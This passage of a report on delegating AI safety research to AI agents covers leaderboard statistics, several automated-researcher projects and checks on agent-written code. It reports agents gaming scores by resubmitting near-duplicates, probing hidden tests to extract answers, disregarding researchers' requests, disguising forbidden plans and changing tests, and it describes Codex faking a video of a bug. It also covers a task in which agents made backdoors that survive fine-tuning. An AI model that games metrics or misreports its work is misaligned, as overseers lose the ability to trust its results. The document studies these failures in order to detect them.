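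If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected best of n scores is 70 + 3 × m(n), where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Submissions of the same model | m(n) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 74.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 76.7% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 77.9% |

The leaderboard gains almost 8 points although the model never changes. A chart of the best score so far would also look like progress, typically rising in four or five steps. The chance that submission k sets a new record is 1/k, so 150 submissions produce, on average, 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150 ≈ 4.6 records after the first score.

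On fresh data, the winner's score would fall back to about 70%. If the agents submit methods that really differ, the winner is probably better than average, but its leaderboard score is still inflated.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, has studied the logs of its own unattended runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents typically work for about 16 hours. They submit pull requests, each with a hypothesis and a result, and can read each other's work. An automatic evaluation scores every pull request on hidden data for a shared leaderboard. A run produces a couple of hundred pull requests, more than a researcher can comfortably read.

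In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle. A model that has learned a bundle should fill in the rest when it sees only some of the items. The score was accuracy on hidden examples, provided the model stayed coherent.

The researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The best score rose steadily, in steps. But one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and begun optimizing directly against the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates so that some would score well by chance.

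This is metric gaming, or reward hacking. The team thinks it did little harm to the run overall, but the researcher missed it. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

In the most successful run, the agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive later training on other data. The test was mistakenly made too easy, and submissions reached the top score at once. Since they could not raise their scores any further, the agents designed harder tests for themselves, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make backdoors survive random fine-tuning.

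The team thinks the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer chase the score. A rerun with one agent fewer had a similar result, so it probably wasn't a fluke. But both runs used the same task, and it may just be one where a harder test is easy to invent. Checking the result was also laborious because the agents had drifted into private jargon. One agent wrote that its pull request "completes the keying x meta 2x2".

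The third run had the vaguest task, which was to gather evidence for a blog post claiming that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. Language models judged the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had discovered almost immediately that the judges could give the same text 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, and all of them ended up resubmitting identical drafts.

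The researchers tried to stop this three times. First, they left comments asking for new ideas, and the agents made slightly larger edits, saw no gain and went back to resubmitting. When the researchers changed the scoring weights, the agents worked out that half the score now came from a simulated debate, ran practice debates on local models, decided that these were noisy too, and returned to resubmitting. Finally, the researchers wrote a draft for the agents to build on. The agents submitted it unchanged, saw a mediocre score and dropped it.

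The agents' original instructions were to maximize the score, and they apparently gave these priority over later requests to do good research. The team concedes that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have made things worse, because it could suggest that honesty mattered less than usual. The agents behaved in much the same way in a rerun that lasted 16 hours instead of 6, used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 and had no human interventions.

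### Asking an agent about its goal

The team found much of this with what it calls a check-in. It copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and questions the copy, so the original agent is not interrupted. The questions include what the agent's current goal is, in its own words, and whether it would behave differently if there were no leaderboard and no competitors. A judge model then compares the answers and the agent's behaviour with the researcher's intention and gives a score from 0 (the agent is only pursuing the measurement) to 100 (it is pursuing the intended result). Researchers can use a drop in the score to decide which part of the run to read.

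When asked, the agent that was submitting near-duplicates said it was treating each submission as an independent draw, because only its best score would count. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

Check-ins also turned up good work that a person had missed. The researcher had dismissed the whole rerun of the blog-post task, but one agent had stopped resubmitting after a restart cleared its context, and had collected data from a research forum to analyse. When it lost first place, it went back to trying to raise its score. Other agents also stopped defending their leaderboard positions at times and used outside AI models to test their claims.

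An agent can lie in a check-in, and the team warns against relying too heavily on the answers. An agent might also sincerely misdescribe what it is doing, and the judge, another language model, can be wrong. A high score is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a low one is a good reason to read the transcript. Researchers can also run check-ins on saved transcripts after a run ends.

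### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two Anthropic projects show what such runs can achieve when the score is better. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

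The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong student would get 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% when trained only on the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after five more days. With the accuracies above, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. As mentioned earlier, the project cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent work.

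The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model from the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted the correct answers by changing the prediction for one test question at a time and checking whether the score went up or down. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten over hundreds of hours.

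Tests on other data are more informative. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets that they hadn't used to develop it. Another good method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried a third method on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The team suspects its own adaptation of the method was at fault.

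In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten narrower problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and send the model to a separate evaluator.

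Each problem had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of those shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore can't do well by exploiting one weak benchmark.

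For each of the ten failures, the agents found a method that worked, and Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for these results than for the leaderboard scores.

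The side effects are less certain. A method failed the check on general abilities only if the trained model was clearly worse, and with 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could miss a drop of 11 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. This check is too weak to support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities.

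The comparison with people also needs care. Twenty-eight safety researchers, each with a relevant publication, had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say that taking the best score biases the agents' figure upwards and that the comparison isn't direct.

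For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison could easily mislead, because the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, whereas the 20% is an average over all the proposals of six people. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Metric gaming was rare in this project. An automated review of the transcripts confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent had just rerun the same model, hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The review could have missed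 some cases, although the agents mostly discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning.

Each attempt in this project began in a fresh session, with a memory file to carry over what the agent had learned. One of the Arcadia agents that returned to real research did so after a restart, so fresh sessions may help keep agents from fixating on the score, though nobody has tested this directly.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap on an automated behaviour audit in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents optimized for that audit, so the result doesn't show that the two versions of Opus 4.8 would be almost equally safe in use.

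### Several agents on one question

Unattended runs often use several agents, which is only worth the extra cost if the agents try different things. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different starting research direction and let nine others choose their own. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. The others soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own predictions.

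The team measured this crowding with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working on each type of method. If nine agents each work on a different type, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If seven work on the same type and the other two each work on a different one, it falls to 1.0 bits.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, and neither did giving a run a single human idea. The tasks may explain the difference. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have a large literature, which the agents surveyed before they started, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy were versions of one published technique. When a good approach is already known, agents lose little by converging on it, but weak-to-strong supervision had no such approach.

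Sharing results also seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents posted their findings, the agents closed 17.1% of the sycophancy gap, down from 23.3%. Each condition was run only once, so this is weak evidence. Shared results also let agents copy each other's tricks, and a leaderboard gives them a reason to. Another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

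A detailed work plan can hinder agents in these runs. Wen and colleagues first made their agents follow fixed steps, from proposing ideas through a small trial to full training. Agents without prescribed steps did better, because they could run a small test of a doubtful assumption before starting a full experiment. This observation comes from the team's development logs, not a controlled comparison. It doesn't contradict the case for detailed instructions in a sweep, where the researcher wants one particular experiment rather than the highest score.

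Running the whole project twice adds less variety than one might expect. Arcadia's reruns produced the same strategies and failures. In the blog-post task, both sets of agents chose the same software library and counted how many of its changes Claude had written, though nobody had suggested this.

### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score for an agent to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. One question was how far researchers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data.

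An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and extra money for GPUs to answer each of two questions and write a conference paper about it. The agent did all the engineering, and it reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the paper. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

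They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but problems followed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

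The agents could ask for AI reviews of their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections the authors later made. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant metric gaming. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, even though an AI reviewer was scoring their drafts. Arcadia's agents behaved very differently towards their AI judges, in one case with the same model. Arcadia had a leaderboard and told its agents to maximize the score, which may explain the difference, but there are too few runs to be sure.

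Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had days to do work that had taken the authors months, and they had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had mostly the same problems, except that this agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Newer models may well do better.

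### How much the laboratories delegate

Figures from AI companies also suggest that agents need a good deal of steering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

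However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure counts a one-line correction the same as a complete change of plan. A model judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, which are probably more common in open-ended research. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

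Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure is for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so the 26% doesn't mean that Claude chooses a quarter of the company's experiments.

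Neither company gives a separate figure for safety teams, but Anthropic's computing figures provide indirect evidence. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and about 12% of the part that AI itself used for research. AI-run work therefore took up roughly twice as large a share of safety computing as of research computing overall. These figures cover only one week, and one large project could have caused the difference.

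### Which tasks suit an unattended run

Wen and colleagues call a problem "outcome-gradable" if a measurement can show whether a solution works. The successful runs had such a measurement, quick experiments, and hidden data for testing the winning solution. For Arcadia's blog post, the only measure of success was noisy opinions.

The measurement has to capture what the researcher wants, and most of the human work now goes into making sure it does. Suppose a team asks agents to find a system prompt that lowers model A's compliance with 300 harmful requests. The easiest solution is a prompt that makes the model refuse everything. The team could add 300 harmless requests and use as the score the geometric mean of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the answer rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would then score 0, while one that gets 90% right on both sets would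 score 90%.

| Job | Suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find a system prompt that makes model A refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones | Yes | Each attempt takes minutes, and new requests can test the winner. |
| Find wordings that get model A to comply | With care | Some winners will have fooled the grader and not the model, so a person has to read them. |
| Explain why model B complies less often | Mostly not | No score separates a true explanation from a plausible one. |
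| Decide what counts as complying | No | The score depends on this decision. |

Mistakes are also harder to notice on the unsuitable jobs, because the only check is human judgment, which can itself be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents doing these "fuzzy" tasks could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

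A short trial can show whether a score will stay reliable when agents optimize for it. Arcadia's agents began to exploit the noisy judges almost immediately, in both the original run and the rerun, so a trial of an hour or two would probably have revealed the problem. Before the trial, the researcher can have the same work scored ten times. If the scores differ by more than the improvement the researcher hopes to see, the agents will discover that they can exploit the noise.

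## Checks that researchers run on agent-written code and results

Most researchers check AI-written code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from the summer of 2025, in each of which a researcher described a single coding task and how they judged the AI's output. Of these accounts, 53% mentioned running the code, 19% reading it, 16% looking at a plot and 7.5% comparing the output with a known result. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% a review by another person.

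The true figures are probably higher, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote down, and someone who looked at a plot must also have run the code. But running code mainly reveals crashes, which agents usually fix anyway. People's confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

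### Eight checks on the parsing error

The earlier parsing error, which saves every missing verdict as a refusal, is a good test of other checks. Of 1,000 verdicts per model, 20 are missing for model A and 200 for model B, which writes longer replies. Both models actually comply with 30% of requests, but the error lowers the measured rates to 29.4% for model A and 24.0% for model B.

The times in this table are rough guesses for an experiment of this size, and assume that the code saves its intermediate files.

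| Check | Researcher's time | Errors it mainly catches | Does it find the parsing error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read raw inputs and outputs | 10 minutes | Broken prompts, cut-off replies, a grader with the wrong definition | Almost certainly |
| Count rows at every stage | 10 minutes | Missing, dropped or duplicated data | Yes, if it counts readable verdicts |
| Run cases with known answers | 30 minutes | Wrong scoring or formulas | Yes, if one case has no verdict |
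| Add a baseline and a condition where the effect must vanish | 30 minutes, plus model calls | Differences that the set-up creates | Only with the right condition |
| Read the lines that define the measurement | 1 hour | Misread instructions, bad defaults | Probably |
| Trace each reported number to a log | 1 hour | Misattributed or invented numbers | No |
| Rerun from a clean checkout | 2 hours, mostly waiting | Unsaved code changes, leftover files | No |
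| Reimplement the core independently | Half a day or more | Errors in logic, misread instructions | Yes, unless the new code also saves 0 |

Reading raw data works best when each row shows the reply, the grader's full output and the saved score. A researcher who reads 20 random rows for model B then has a 99% chance of seeing a missing verdict. Without the grader's output, the only suspicious rows are compliant replies with a score of 0. These make up 6% of B's rows, so the chance of seeing one in a sample of 20 is only 71% (1 − 0.94^20). Adding the five longest replies to the sample would help, because code often fails on extreme inputs.

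The researcher should open the files rather than rely on an agent's account of them. *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes* suggests having the agent build a visual instead of trusting its analysis, but an agent can fake a visual too. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a 2025 case in which Codex had to find the change that introduced a bug. Codex named a plausible change and produced a video of the feature working before it and failing after it. When the writer tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he or she found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

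Row counts can match even when something is wrong. Models A and B both have 1,000 each of requests, replies, grader outputs and saved scores. Only a count of readable verdicts reveals the problem, with 980 for A and 800 for B. An agent that just checks whether every request has a score will correctly report that it does, but miss the unreadable verdicts.

For the known-answer check, the researcher writes a few grader outputs by hand, along with the score each should produce. These outputs should include a clear yes, a clear no, a verdict with extra words around it, an empty output and one that stops mid-sentence. The last two should produce `null`, but this code produces 0. The check can also catch scoring errors like one zihaoliu describes, in which a benchmark script accepted "$5" but not "5 dollars" and so lowered DeepSeek-R1's ranking. Similarly, a safety grader that looks only for "cannot"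 would miss the refusal "I will not help you".

*Agentic Coding Ascension Notes* warns that agents sometimes change tests to make them pass, so the researcher should write the expected scores and keep them where the agent can't edit them.

A baseline is useful only if the error would change its score. A model that refuses everything scores 0% with or without the parsing error. A model that complies with everything should score 100%, but if its replies are as long as B's, the error will lower its score to about 80%.

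Researchers can create a condition where the effect must vanish by swapping the labels A and B at random within each request and recomputing the gap. Over many repeats, the gap should average zero and be significant at the usual level only about 5% of the time. This check can reveal a wrong standard-error formula, but it would miss the parsing error, because swapping the labels also removes the difference in length. A better test for the parsing error is to pad A's replies with harmless text until they are as long as B's. A's score should stay the same, but the error would lower it to about 24%. However, a researcher has to suspect that length matters before thinking of this test.

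In interpretability research, the equivalent is ablation, which zihaoliu recommends. If a researcher thinks a neuron causes a model to deceive, they can set the neuron's activation to zero and see whether the deception stops. If it continues, the neuron was at most correlated with deception.

Only a few lines of code define the measurement, even in a large repository. In the running example, they are the grader's instructions, the code that extracts the verdict, the sampling settings, the formula for the interval, and anything that drops rows or fills in missing values. Searching Python code for `except`, `dropna` and `fillna` finds many of the risky places in a minute, including the line in this example that returns 0.

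Tracing a number to a log catches the misattributed numbers that agents often report, but it doesn't catch the parsing error. Model B's 24.0% matches the log, which has 240 ones among 1,000 saved scores. The scores themselves are wrong, and a researcher will notice only by also checking the grader's raw outputs.

A clean checkout is a fresh copy of the saved code, without the files or settings that have built up on the researcher's machine. Rerunning the analysis there reveals results that depend on an unsaved edit or an old notebook variable. It doesn't reveal the parsing error, because the same code computes the same 24.0% from the same grader outputs.

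To reimplement the core, someone writes the grading and analysis again from a written description, without seeing the original code, and should then compare the results row by row. If the new version saves `null` for a missing verdict, the two versions disagree on 220 of the 2,000 rows, and those rows show where the problem is. Anthropic's *long running Claude* describes a similar approach for software that simulates the physics of the early universe. The agent compares its results with those of an existing program and uses the disagreements to find its own errors.

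Using the same coding model for both versions weakens this check, because the model may well save missing verdicts as 0 again. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes an option that takes less work for complex experiments, asking the agent for a single file that reproduces the main result. The researcher can read the file from top to bottom and run it, which makes the method much easier to understand. However, the agent may copy the faulty code into the new file.

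### Keeping the records that checks need

Most of these checks are possible only if someone has kept a record of how the result was produced, called its provenance. This includes the code version, data, settings, random seeds and logs. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* recommends making it easy to tell how any saved file was made.

Published research agents often don't meet this standard. Besides code, seeds and traces, the August 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues also counted the systems that disclosed their prompts and how they selected results:

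| Disclosed | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported results were selected | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

An execution trace is a log of what happened during a run. With only the code, an outsider can run the experiment again but can't find out what happened the first time. If the new result differs, the cause could be chance, a newer model version or a mistake in the original run.

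One person did most of the labeling for the survey. A second person, who saw only the abstracts, agreed on the released files for nine of ten sampled systems. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether any of the released code still runs, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems that an outsider could rerun. The survey covers systems that do research by themselves, so the figures may differ for safety teams that use ordinary coding agents.

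*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a test of how much code and logs help a language model detect flaws in the work of AI scientist systems. Given only the paper a system had written, the model did about as well as a coin flip. Adding the code and logs raised its accuracy from 46% to 80% for leaked test data, from 49% to 74% for misleading metrics, and from 54% to 70% for results picked after the fact. Because the code and logs were added together, the experiment can't show which of them helped more.

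Good records also make errors easier to fix. If the team in the running example has kept the grader's outputs, it can correct the parser and recompute both rates in minutes. If it has kept only the models' replies, it has to grade all 2,000 again, which costs about $20 at the prices used earlier. If it has kept only the scores, it has to repeat the whole experiment for about $63. Both costs are small, but repeating the experiment produces different replies, so the team can no longer establish what went wrong in the original run.

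File names are a poor substitute for these records. zihaoliu describes a researcher who finds `results_final_v2.csv` and assumes the latest code produced it, when it came from a run three weeks earlier, before an important bug fix. A separate folder for each run, as in the repository layout described earlier, would prevent this.

### Which checks safety groups report using

Published accounts from safety groups describe only some of these habits, such as the labelled notebooks at Goodfire. According to zihaoliu, METR runs every task in its agent evaluations in a fresh container and records what the agent does. When METR looked for reward hacking, its automatic detectors raised so many false alarms that a person had to review every run they flagged. These practices apply to the agents METR tests and don't show how its staff check their own analysis code.

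Two projects described earlier also used versions of the checks in the table. Deng at METR compared a judge model's time estimates with 34 estimates made by humans, which is similar to running cases with known answers. Anthropic's researchers tested the winning training methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, to rule out methods that only worked on the original tests.

*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes its writer's actual routine, though the writer may not work on safety. They briefly check each implementation for major mistakes and ask for the single-file version only when they need to understand a complex experiment.

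Much of the other advice comes without evidence that researchers follow it. zihaoliu recommends putting every experiment in a container and fixing every random seed, but gives no evidence of how many safety teams do so. None of these accounts describes a safety group that routinely counts rows at each stage, tests a condition where the effect must disappear, or reimplements the core of an agent's experiment. Groups may do all of this without writing about it, since few people publish their checking routines.

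### The dispute over reading the code

People disagree most about whether researchers still need to read and understand the code. Some staff at AI companies have already mostly stopped reading it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says staff have to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first produced.

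Bodkin and colleagues consider it meaningless to approve AI-written work without understanding it. They propose that independent auditors question the team responsible for an experiment or piece of code, much as examiners question a PhD student about a thesis. The meeting might last 90 minutes, and nobody could use AI to answer. At least one person on the team would have to thoroughly understand each part of the design, implementation and process. The team would need good familiarity with the results, but wouldn't have to explain how a neural network works internally beyond what the field knows. If the team failed, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem.

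Researchers who judge code by its results and fix whatever looks wrong are more likely to look for bugs when a result disappoints them. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments on a new safety method, and ten contain a bug, with five bugs making the method look better and five making it look worse. The team investigates the disappointing results thoroughly and finds four of the five bugs there, but finds only one of the five behind the pleasing results. This halves the number of bugs, but four of the remaining five make the method look safer than it is.

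*Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* takes nearly the opposite position for short projects. In it, BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, advises participants in a 30-hour research sprint to have AI write all of their code. BlueDot argues that participants should use the sprint to practise research taste, which means choosing good experiments and learning from surprising results. Practising research taste takes many attempts, and participants who spend hours on code get fewer of them.

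The arithmetic supports BlueDot's view. If an experiment takes one hour of thought and four hours of coding by hand, a 30-hour sprint has room for six experiments. If an agent cuts the coding to 15 minutes, the sprint has room for 24.

BlueDot agrees that the code must implement the intended experiment, but its way of checking this is weak. It tells participants to ask the model that wrote the code to summarize it, then keep asking questions until they are confident. The physics agents in PRBench often described a method correctly and then implemented it wrongly, so a correct summary is weak evidence that the code is correct. Confidence is also a poor reason to stop checking, given what O'Brien and colleagues found. Participants could do the first two checks in the table instead. If they spent half an hour checking each experiment, the sprint would still have room for 17 experiments, almost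 three times as many as with hand-written code.

Another option is to replace code review with much heavier testing. *Agentic test processes* draws on its author's ten years at Centaur, a processor design company that had no code review by default and few hand-written tests. About 1,000 machines constantly ran tests, most of them newly generated at random, and the author reports that fewer than one serious bug a year reached users. Because of this experience, the author is comfortable shipping AI-written software that nobody has reviewed.

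Part of this applies to experiments. A test program could cut off valid grader outputs at random points and check that the parser saves `null` whenever the verdict is missing, which would reveal the parsing error within seconds. But somebody has to think of that rule, and the writer finds that language models are bad at choosing what to test without close direction. No such rule exists for the most important decisions in the experiment, such as what counts as complying. Centaur also had about one test engineer for every designer, which few research groups could afford.

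### Choosing checks by what depends on the result

How much of the code a researcher should understand depends largely on what happens if the result is wrong. Hughes and Perez's distinction between quick exploratory work and longer projects is also useful when choosing checks.

Suppose 5% of experiments contain a silent error and a set of checks finds 80% of them. If an exploratory plot is wrong, the researcher might waste an eight-hour day on the next experiment. The checks then save 0.05 × 0.80 × 8 = 0.32 hours on average, so they are worth doing if they take less than about 19 minutes, which is roughly enough time to read some rows and count the rest.

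If the result is a published claim, other groups may spend 500 hours building on it. The same calculation then gives 20 hours of checking, which is enough for every check in the table. Researchers might still skip some checks, because other groups would lose most of the time wasted if the claim were wrong.

This calculation doesn't work well for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use, because a mistake could lead to a dangerous deployment. Researchers can usually count on later work to expose an error, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out that this may happen too late if a company has already deployed the system.

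A reasonable division would be:

| Use of the result | Checks | Who should understand the code |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory plot | Read raw rows and count them at each stage | The researcher knows what the grader scores as compliance. |
| Published claim | All except perhaps the reimplementation | An author can explain every line that defines the measurement. |
| Evidence in a safety case | All eight, with a different person doing the reimplementation | The team can answer an outsider's questions without AI. |

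BlueDot's advice is adequate for exploratory plots if better checks are added, and safety cases call for the standard that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Their full audit would be excessive for most published papers, but a small team can copy the useful part by having a colleague spend 15 minutes asking the researcher how the experiment works. The colleague could ask, "What does the code save when the grader gives no verdict?" If the researcher had to look up the answer, that would be enough to expose the parsing error.

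Understanding the code isn't enough, even for a safety case, because some problems appear only in the data. Someone could understand every line of the parser and still not know that the grader runs out of space on long replies.

Results can also become more important without anyone noticing. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes leaving most work only partly verified and returning to a result when it becomes "load-bearing", meaning that other work depends on it. This saves time, but someone has to notice when a result becomes load-bearing. An exploratory plot might go into a slide, then a grant proposal, then the introduction of a paper. A simple rule would be to do the next level of checks before a result leaves the team or a second experiment relies on it.

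### When agents produce more than people can check

When researchers wrote code by hand, they had to check some of it along the way. *Integration and Collaboration in AI Research Work* observes that an agent's code arrives finished, so the researcher still has to understand it. The essay calls the accumulated unchecked work verification debt, and Goodfire calls it validation debt.

Goodfire distinguishes between deep and shallow debt. Software debt is deep because an agent can build an application too complex for anyone to understand. People then have to rely on agents for every later fix or extension, which makes the problem worse. Experiments create shallow debt because researchers can still work on a related question when they have unread results.

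This is true only until someone uses the unread results. If 5% of unchecked results are wrong and a conclusion relies on five of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one is wrong. With ten, the chance is 40%. An agent that reads old conclusions before proposing new experiments can easily build on several unchecked results in this way. Shared evaluation code is also a serious risk if nobody has checked it, because every later experiment depends on it.

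The best measurements of how AI coding tools affect code review come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

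The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

People did more reviewing, even though the percentage of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number without one rose from 61 to about 245. Each reviewer seems to have kept reviewing carefully at about the same pace, and nearly all of the additional pull requests had no human reviewer's comment.

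Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality didn't drop sharply. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The share of undone changes would be even less informative for experiments, because developers undo changes when users complain about a broken product, but nobody complains about a compliance rate that is 6 points too low. The study also covers only one company, which gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools.

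Open-source projects show a similar lack of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests to popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line.

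None of these studies measures review in a safety group, though Goodfire considers it the main bottleneck. A group limited by review can base the number of experiments it starts on the time it has to check them. If a researcher can spend two hours a day on checks and each result needs 20 minutes, the agents should produce about six results a day, even if they could produce thirty.

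## Using agents to check other agents' work

When agents finish thirty results a day and a researcher has time to check six, other agents could check the rest. A critic agent reviews another agent's code, transcript or conclusions. Critic agents can be very good at finding claims that contradict a well-kept record of a run. They are much worse at judging whether finished code does what somebody asked for, and in one large test they did barely better than chance.

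### Five ways to arrange a review

The simplest arrangement is a review after the run. The researcher gives the critic the original instructions, the code, the transcript and the report, and asks it to list any errors and cite the line or file that shows each one. In the parsing example, the critic might point out model B's missing verdicts. By then, though, the first agent may have spent hours on a faulty run.

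A critic can also monitor a run in progress. Goodfire does this with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as before an edit. If a download fails and the agent is about to plot invented data, the critic can intervene. This costs more because the critic reads at every step. At the price used earlier, reading 20,000 tokens at each of 100 steps costs $16, while reading a 200,000-token transcript once at the end costs $1.60.

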